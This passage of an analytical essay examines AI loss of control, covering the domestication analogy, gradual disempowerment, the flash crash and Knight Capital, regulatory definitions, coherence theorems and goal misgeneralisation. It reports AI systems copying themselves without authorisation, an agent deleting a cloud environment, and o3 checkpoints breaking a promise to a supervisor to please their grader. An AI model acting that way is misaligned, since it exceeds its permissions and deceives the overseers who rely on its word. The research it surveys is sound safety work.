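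Boudry welcomed the distinction, which closely matches his own between domestic and feral animals, but he disagreed about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. The paper cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. This system uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps promising versions for further rewriting. Boudry pointed out that these agents reproduce only if they do well on programming tests that people chose, so people still control the breeding.

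Müller and his co-authors had a more basic objection to the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which have no effect on whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because of their superior cognitive ability. Boudry answered that people have bred chess computers for skill for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess computer gets better only at chess. Developers select agents for their ability to overcome obstacles on computer networks, and many of the controls on those agents are obstacles of that kind.

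They also questioned whether AI has a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past a filter. Boudry replied that countless farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. If some of them have bad intentions, the harm still comes from human purposes. That is a fair defence of his claim about natural selection, but a criminal could still breed a system that escapes human control.

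PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied on 2 July (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026). They argued that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but should expect about 100 failures once users have given it 100 million tasks. They added that deception gives a system leverage over people, however the deception arises. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They said that none of this behaviour had evolved, but that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They wanted immediate regulation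 because the worst outcome was the collapse of human society.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to this appeal to precaution because he thinks it ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames the same principle for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He agrees that breeders would see only outward behaviour, but says this has been true of dog breeders for thousands of years. He does not discuss the copying experiments, a significant omission because control of reproduction is his own test of whether a system is domesticated. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS (Rana and Singh, 2026), argues that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need such controls.

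Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he mentions that early humans were an exception, driving several species of large animals to extinction because a uniquely intelligent species was competing with much less intelligent ones. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI as well as with people. LeCun relied on the same defence in 2019, and it works only if the supposedly obedient systems really are obedient and are about as capable as the feral ones.

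The comparison with breeding is still the best of the three versions of the objection. It applies to systems in use as well as idle ones, and it explains why greater intelligence need not lead to resistance to control, because developers decide what training rewards and can select against resistance wherever they see it. This gives some reason to think that people could train controllable systems, provided that they want to and can tell which systems are controllable.

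## How control can be lost to systems that want nothing

People could lose control of an AI system even if the objection is entirely right and the system has no feelings, will or functional goals. This is because control also depends on what people can do. Ze Shen Chin and colleagues develop this reply in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that people reach only by luck, such as winning a lottery.

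The goals in this definition belong to people. A bus company has lost control of its timetable if its buses no longer run on time, whether the cause is a computer that resists its operators, a broken computer or heavy snow. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

### Four conditions for control

According to Chin and colleagues, a person, company or society is in control only if it can set and change its goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings produce, and parts that work towards compatible ends. An AI system can undermine any of these conditions without aiming at anything.

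A company may spend so much on an AI system built for one purpose that it can no longer afford to change that purpose. Managers may also let software suggest their goals, and it tends to suggest revenue growth, lower costs and market share because these are easy to measure. The company's official aims can then drift from what its owners care about, even though no single decision was clearly wrong.

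A thermostat runs the simplest such loop. AI systems now sense, decide and intervene in more serious settings, and can fail at each step. Errors in facial recognition have led police to arrest the wrong people. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of one of Amazon's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Putting a person in the loop does not always help, because people who use a system for a long time tend to accept its recommendations.

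The condition about capacity comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, even if its thermostat works. AI can reduce people's capacity by letting their skills lapse. In experiments cited by Chin and colleagues, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. AI can also increase the load. For example, it makes fakes much easier to produce than to check, and a court that can examine a few doubtful pieces of evidence may be unable to examine thousands.

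The payments company Klarna lost capacity by choosing to shrink its workforce. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. After the cuts, Klarna found that service had got worse in unusual cases and began hiring again. Its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far.

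Parts of a system can also work against each other even when each does what its owner intended. Two Amazon booksellers used automatic pricing programs that drove the price of one book above $23 million. Suppose, with invented figures, that one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's and the other always sets its price 25 per cent above. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds. Neither program wants a high price, or anything else, but together they kept both sellers from selling the book.

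Chin and colleagues accept that this definition makes losing control an everyday event, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections. Klarna's trouble with customer service is very different from the lasting loss of control that worries writers on superintelligence. To connect the two, Chin and colleagues distinguish between levels of control. A failure at one level becomes a catastrophe when no higher level can contain it. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers would probably have reached New York.

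### Two failures in the stock market

Two well-documented accidents show how far a failure can go before anyone understands what is happening. Both involved ordinary trading programs much simpler than a language model.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the staff report of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its executive summary. The main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent on the day when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent, then rebounded almost as fast. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5 per cent, 10 per cent or more before recovering.

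The trigger was a sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that let traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the investment blog post *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*, a fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect its shares against further losses. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company left the selling to a program, which sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished within 20 minutes.

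The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy, but trading can also be heavy because frightened traders are selling to one another. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorbed the first sales, but CNNMoney (2010) reported that the program reacted to rising volume by selling more. According to *Crash Cart* (2010), by CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton, traders who profit from price differences between markets then moved to other exchanges, and the disruption spread within minutes. The fall in the E-Mini ended after the Chicago exchange's computers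 automatically paused trading in it for five seconds.

According to the SEC, Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, had left an old, unused function in its router, the software that sends customers' orders to the market. In late July 2012, it installed new code in the router incorrectly. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, explains that the old function still worked on one of Knight's servers. When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, the function broke them into smaller orders and sent those out. It could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

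The router had 212 small orders to fill. The SEC found that in 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

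The law firm WilmerHale notes that Knight's trading system had sent certain employees 97 automatic emails identifying an error. Quimbee explains that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody reviewed them before the market opened. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but had not connected it to the part of the system that entered orders, so trading did not stop when the firm passed its own financial limits. The loop that Chin and colleagues describe therefore broke in the middle, because the system detected the fault but the information did not lead to a decision in time. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that an off switch is useful only to somebody who knows when to use it.

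Neither program passes the behavioural test for having a functional goal that could explain the damage. The selling program sold regardless of price, so it wasn't steering towards a good sale. Knight's router could not detect whether it had filled an order, so it could not have been steering towards filling it. The accidents therefore show that a machine need not want anything to do serious harm faster than its owners can react.

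The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure do not show that harm from systems without goals can be permanent. Prices recovered the same afternoon in 2010, and Knight stopped its router the same morning in 2012. Other traders, exchanges and regulators kept control throughout, and Knight bore most of the damage from its own failure. A loss of this kind would last only if something prevented people from recovering.

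### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars, so they can't neglect people entirely. The authors think the second reason matters more, but that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people in this way. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and every one does exactly what its user asks.

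Their account begins with the economy. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, a share that has changed little in over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want mainly because people have wages to spend. Several pressures could change this. A company that requires human review of every decision may lose business to a faster one that does not. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for people but not for software. Workers who expect a machine to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes the machine more necessary.

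The change might be hard to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI makes the economy four times as large while labour's share falls to 20 per cent. Workers now receive 80 units, a third more than before, but their share of all spending has fallen by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer but have less say in what the economy produces. If labour's share then falls to 5 per cent, workers receive 20 units, a third of what they started with. This is closer to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The example leaves out income from investments and state benefits, which could keep people comfortable but would not restore their bargaining power as workers.

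Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, where they treat ideas and customs as competing for people to adopt them. An ideology that ruins everyone who believes it tends to die out with its believers, which limits the spread of harmful ideas. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading after it no longer benefits any human community. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the text on which developers trained later models. Models from other companies could then produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

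A state needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and it has to consider the risk of revolt. AI could supply the revenue, do the official work and watch for unrest. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Elections might continue, but elected politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Oil states provide some evidence for the argument, but the evidence is mixed. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so a need for taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

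Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would correct each other. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, for instance, citizens would become dependent on the government just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues believe that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

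*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event that defines it. Society would then have to do much of the work of preventing harm after the systems are built, by managing how it adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario has technology driving events while people passively go along, and that all the feedback in it makes matters worse. In real societies, he argues, people notice what is happening, interpret it and organise against it, which can slow, redirect or reverse a trend. They can react even before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He also thinks the scenario neglects conflict, since it shows society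 moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

Klarna is a small example in Jedlička's favour, because it replaced people with AI, disliked the result and hired again. But Kulveit and colleagues consider strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, and expect AI to weaken these defences. Jedlička is right that they do not establish how quickly or how far. His own alternative is not very reassuring, because he expects the approach of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology has much effect. The disagreement is over whether people would resist soon enough and strongly enough, which nobody can determine by studying AI systems alone.

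### What the official definitions require

The main official texts on loss of control do not require the AI to have goals. If they did, governments could ignore cases involving systems without goals when they enforce rules on the subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international group of experts, both define loss of control by what people can no longer do. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal mentions goals, but only as one item in a list.

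| Text | What counts as loss of control | Must the AI have goals? | Must the loss be lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Not necessarily |
| California's SB 53 | An incident that developers must report, with no full working definition | No | Not specified |
| *Singapore Consensus* (2025 wording) | Advanced AI operates outside human control | No | Yes, in that there is no clear way to regain control |
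| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI breaks its rules, resists shutdown, pursues unintended goals or is otherwise unpredictable and harmful | Only under some items | No |

The wording of the last two rows comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who complain that no definition is clear enough to act on. The definitions they compared differ on how intelligent the AI must be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back. Other industries offered little help, since one regulator uses "loss of control" for a skidding car and another uses it for stolen personal data. Stix and colleagues fear that officials will raise false alarms over minor faults and miss early signs of serious ones.

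The complaint is fair. A model that nobody could shut down for an hour might count as a loss of control under the EU's wording, but it would not under the Singapore wording. Even "shut down" is ambiguous, because Knight did shut down its router, but too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that work inside the companies developing them, includes time in its definition. It defines control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition would cover both scheming and malfunctioning agents.

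Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They name two possible triggers, a system with the wrong aims and a "pure malfunction" that involves no wrong aims. They expect that pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if developers learned to give AI systems exactly the right aims. Because they leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, their scheme has no clear place for a world in which people survive but permanently lose their influence.

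### Whether people could simply switch it off

A critic can accept all of this and still be unworried. A system that wants nothing will not hide its mistakes, copy itself to another machine or argue against being turned off. People can switch it off, repair the damage and write a better rule, as they did after the flash crash. On this view, goals matter because they could make a loss of control permanent.

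The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for relying on ordinary safeguards in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea of it as a separate species. They expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they think people can keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. A columnist for the technology site ITWeb agrees that AI needs no ambitions to cause major harm, but blames excessive permissions and poor supervision. The columnist wants independent testing and clear rules about who can halt a launch.

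Knight's accident might have cost about $10 million instead of $460 million if the firm had connected its risk tool to its order system and trading had stopped after one minute. Stix and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. Such measures are also more dependable against a system without goals than against one that is trying to evade them. If three independent checks each miss one fault in 20, all three will miss only one fault in 8,000. A system trying to get past the checks might look for that fault, but a broken system would produce it only by chance.

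That calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If all three rely on the same AI model and miss the same faults, one fault in 20 gets through. This is a realistic worry because, according to an estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. Some things with no goals are also hard to turn off, such as a computer virus that has already spread.

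Speed is another difficulty. In a scenario that Carlucci and colleagues put together from AI developers' public documents, monitoring can lag 30 minutes behind an agent's actions. They point out that this delay can make an otherwise sound safeguard useless. At the rate Knight was losing money, half an hour would cost about $300 million. Automatic cut-offs help when somebody knows in advance what to measure, such as a falling price or spending. A cut-off is much harder to write for an agent that is changing thousands of files, because the dangerous change may look like all the others.

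Dependence is harder to fix, because an off switch can work perfectly and still be useless. Suppose an AI system runs a country's payments. If a tenth of the people who could do the work without it leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about 35 per cent remain after 10 years and 12 per cent after 20. The government can still turn the system off at any time, but if it does, nobody will be paid the next day. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the government has lost control whether the system is on or off, because it can no longer reliably achieve what it wants. Dependence alone is not a disaster. Modern countries could not do without electricity, yet few people say that they have lost control to it. But engineers understand power stations and can repair them, and nobody relies on a power station to decide who gets a loan. The danger is greatest where people depend on a system's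 judgement and can no longer check it.

People may be unable to cut back on AI even if they would all prefer to use less of it. Suppose that ten companies each gain 5 from replacing their staff with AI, and that each replacement costs every one of the ten companies 1, because customers have less money to spend. If they all do it, each gains 5 and loses 10, ending up 5 worse off than if none had. Yet a company that stops alone gives up 5 and saves only 1, so none has a reason to switch its AI off, even though each could. Laws and treaties sometimes solve problems like this. For example, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is slowly recovering. But AI is far more valuable to the countries that use it than those chemicals were, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also weaken the governments and voters who would have to agree to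 limit it.

The reply that people can switch a system off therefore works for sudden accidents, if they build the safeguards in advance. It is weaker against slow dependence, because the remedies are keeping people skilled, maintaining alternatives and reaching agreements, all of which cost money and bring little benefit until something goes wrong. Nobody has shown that societies will fail to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident and Kulveit is pessimistic, but both views are forecasts about politics and institutions.

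### How this differs from a takeover

This reply supports only the claim that people might become unable to direct their own institutions, while the machines either do as they are told or break down. It does not support the claim that a superintelligent system would set out to disempower people, or the prediction, from the argument from instrumental goals, that such a system would work against attempts to correct it. The reply assumes that people will hand over essential work, let their own skills lapse and fail to agree on taking the work back, but it assumes nothing about what AI wants. Anyone who uses Knight Capital to defend a prediction of deliberate takeover is defending a different claim, and in that case could fairly be accused of retreating to a more modest one.

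The two arguments also need different evidence. Researchers can catch a model lying in a test and still learn little about whether a hospital could run without it. To measure dependence, an investigator would need to know how many staff can still do the work by hand, how long it takes to halt a system and undo what it did, and how many rival services rely on the same model.

One kind of loss could still lead to the other. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People could reach that state by relying for years on systems that want nothing. A malfunction might then be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a later system with harmful goals would not have to seize power that people had already given it.

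## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals with it

Active loss of control, unlike gradual dependence, requires systems that pursue goals. An agent working on a task has a functional goal for as long as the task lasts. People disagree about whether systems that become good enough at long, difficult work will also acquire goals that are broad, outlast the task or differ from the ones people assigned. Those who expect this base their arguments on the logic of consistent choice, how training works, what long tasks require and what customers will pay for.

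### Money pumps and consistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap anything it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. It pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B and 1 to swap B for A, which leaves it with A again and 3 units poorer. After 33 rounds it has 1 unit left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent can escape the standard version by foreseeing the whole series of offers and refusing the first, but that other versions work even against agents who look ahead.

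Writers on AI risk have connected this to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin-flip between X and Z to a coin-flip between Y and Z.
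- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it likes some gamble between X and Z better than Y, and likes some other gamble between them less than Y.

The argument is that a very capable agent would not let anyone exploit it, so its preferences would meet the conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility. It would then have the usual reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

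The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any robot, we can define a function that assigns 1 to each action the robot would take after a given history of events, and 0 to every other action. The robot then always earns the maximum, even if it twitches at random because someone has connected its motors to a random number generator. The victim of the money pump also maximises a function of this kind. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will gather resources, since the twitching robot maximises one and will not even protect its battery.

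The argument becomes persuasive again if the agent's utility depends on outcomes in the world, such as the number of paperclips, rather than on its own sequence of movements. This is an extra premise, which the argument's defenders usually support by pointing to training. If developers score a system on the results it eventually achieves, a system that goes round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove that behavior. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but denies that a theorem about consistent choice proves it. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure to be consistent still pushes systems toward having goals.

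The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing a strategy that it considers worse than another it could choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

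Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

Such an agent can also lose money. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone because it has already turned down the egg and the dollar. He proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and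 it can foresee the offers, the rule never forces it to act against its preferences.

Real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley answers that any loss is then due to ignorance, not to a defect in the agent's preferences. This is a good defence of such an agent's rationality, but it does not show whether training would produce one. Gustafsson also argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other difficulties. Thornley still seems to be right on the mathematical point. The later essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

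Incomplete preferences might help with control. An agent with a preferential gap between stopping now and finishing later might have no reason to accept even a small loss to disable its off switch.

### How much goal-directedness is enough

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) herself later doubted that the pressure towards consistency would have the effect the argument needs. She points out that exact utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real system is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about.

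Grace imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off. A better one also opens and closes the windows. Much further along, a system might upgrade the house, buy research on insulation and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Only the last is a threat, but people could reasonably say that all of them have the goal of controlling the room's temperature. She thinks that many useful systems could stay near the harmless end. A house-cleaning robot, for example, might run on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy ordinary houses but never discover a strange new way to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to redesign itself.

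An inconsistent system also doesn't necessarily become more consistent when it tries to correct itself. In Grace's example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. Its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

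Her more important point is that the forces pushing systems towards goal-directedness have finite strength, and disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured either. An argument that identifies such a force without estimating its strength cannot show that systems will become goal-directed enough to cause disaster, or when. The same applies to the power-seeking theorems, which rely on counting possible rewards rather than measuring what training produces.

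### Goals that training did not intend

If two different tendencies produce the same scores throughout training, the network may learn either one. It may then behave exactly as its developers hoped until circumstances change.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

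Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary loss of skill. An agent that falls into a pit in an unfamiliar level has lost its skill, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to reach the wrong place. To make the distinction precise, they ask whether an agent's behaviour is better explained as pursuing some reward or as following a fixed routine that aims at nothing. If the first explanation predicts the agent's movements better and the agent still scores badly, it is pursuing a goal other than the assigned one.

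We can test for a functional goal by comparing how well explanations with and without a goal predict the agent's paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hypothesis "it is heading for the right-hand end" gives each path the agent takes a probability of 0.5, while the best routine without a goal gives each path 0.1. The first explanation is then 5 times better supported after one level, and 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 million, times better supported after ten.

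Other games gave similar results. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the researchers had moved the cheese. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to gather them all before opening the remaining chests, treating key collection almost as a goal in itself even though the extra keys were useless.

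The problem in CoinRun was easy to remedy. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which two tendencies to separate. Developers of a general agent would have to think of the relevant differences in advance, and some may occur only in situations they cannot safely create, such as a real opportunity to escape control.

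Thorstad thinks that such examples give little support to fears of catastrophe, because none shows misgeneralisation nearly as extreme as the argument requires. Running past a coin is certainly far from disempowering humanity. He adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. But recent work suggests that a model may understand what people want and still not do it.

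In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. The copies had received no safety training. The researchers asked whether the model aimed at what its developers wanted or at the approval of its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. The two usually agree, so it is not possible to tell from behaviour alone which one the model is aiming at.

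They separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each side wanted but not how AI systems behaved, so the model had no described behaviour to copy. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

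| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example, the late copy wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would look at the unit tests, and decided to break the promise. The model recognized the conflict and could describe what its developers wanted, but it still followed the grader.

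The same pattern appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later copies sided more strongly than earlier ones with the grader against users, the leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, later and earlier copies behaved much the same. This makes it unlikely that the later copies had merely become more responsive to everyone's wishes. But the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks, and the copies were not the product OpenAI released.

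This result complicates Alex Turner's warning that a trained network need not aim at reward. The CoinRun agent's behaviour supports his view, since it gave up reward to reach the end of the level. The late copies of o3 had instead moved towards whatever they believed would earn a high score. Neither system had quite the goal its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because both would produce the same behaviour as long as a grader was present. The difference would matter if the grader were absent or the system could take control of it.

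### What happens to goals in unfamiliar surroundings

One could object that a goal acquired by accident in training would not persist outside it, and that the system would behave erratically rather than pursue anything with determination. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 small agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which one it reached first.

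They then asked whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices, as chess ratings predict who will win a game. For example, if an agent picks A over B 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C just as often, it should pick A over C 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1). No set of scores would fit an agent with the circular preferences of the money pump. Scores calculated from some pairings predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so their training had not required them to rank objects consistently.

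An agent that had learned to seek one shape in the first stage also kept some of its attraction to it after learning to seek another in the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change what it ended up preferring. Developers of language models train in stages too, and often rely on later stages to correct faults from earlier ones. Agents in mazes are very different from language models, so this result is only a reason to check whether later training has replaced an earlier goal or merely added another. Brown and Young found that a fairly simple model of an agent's training history predicted its later preferences well, which is somewhat encouraging.

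The experiment modestly supports the idea that consistent preferences can arise without anyone asking for them. It does not show that the agents would gather resources or resist interference to get their favourite objects, because the mazes gave them no opportunity to do either.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that competence and goals are connected almost by definition. People at the time pointed out that language models did not seem to want anything. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that both observations described the same fact.

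He uses "wanting" as the book does, to mean steering towards a target despite obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Long tasks in the real world keep producing surprises, and a system that switched to a new aim after each one would rarely finish.

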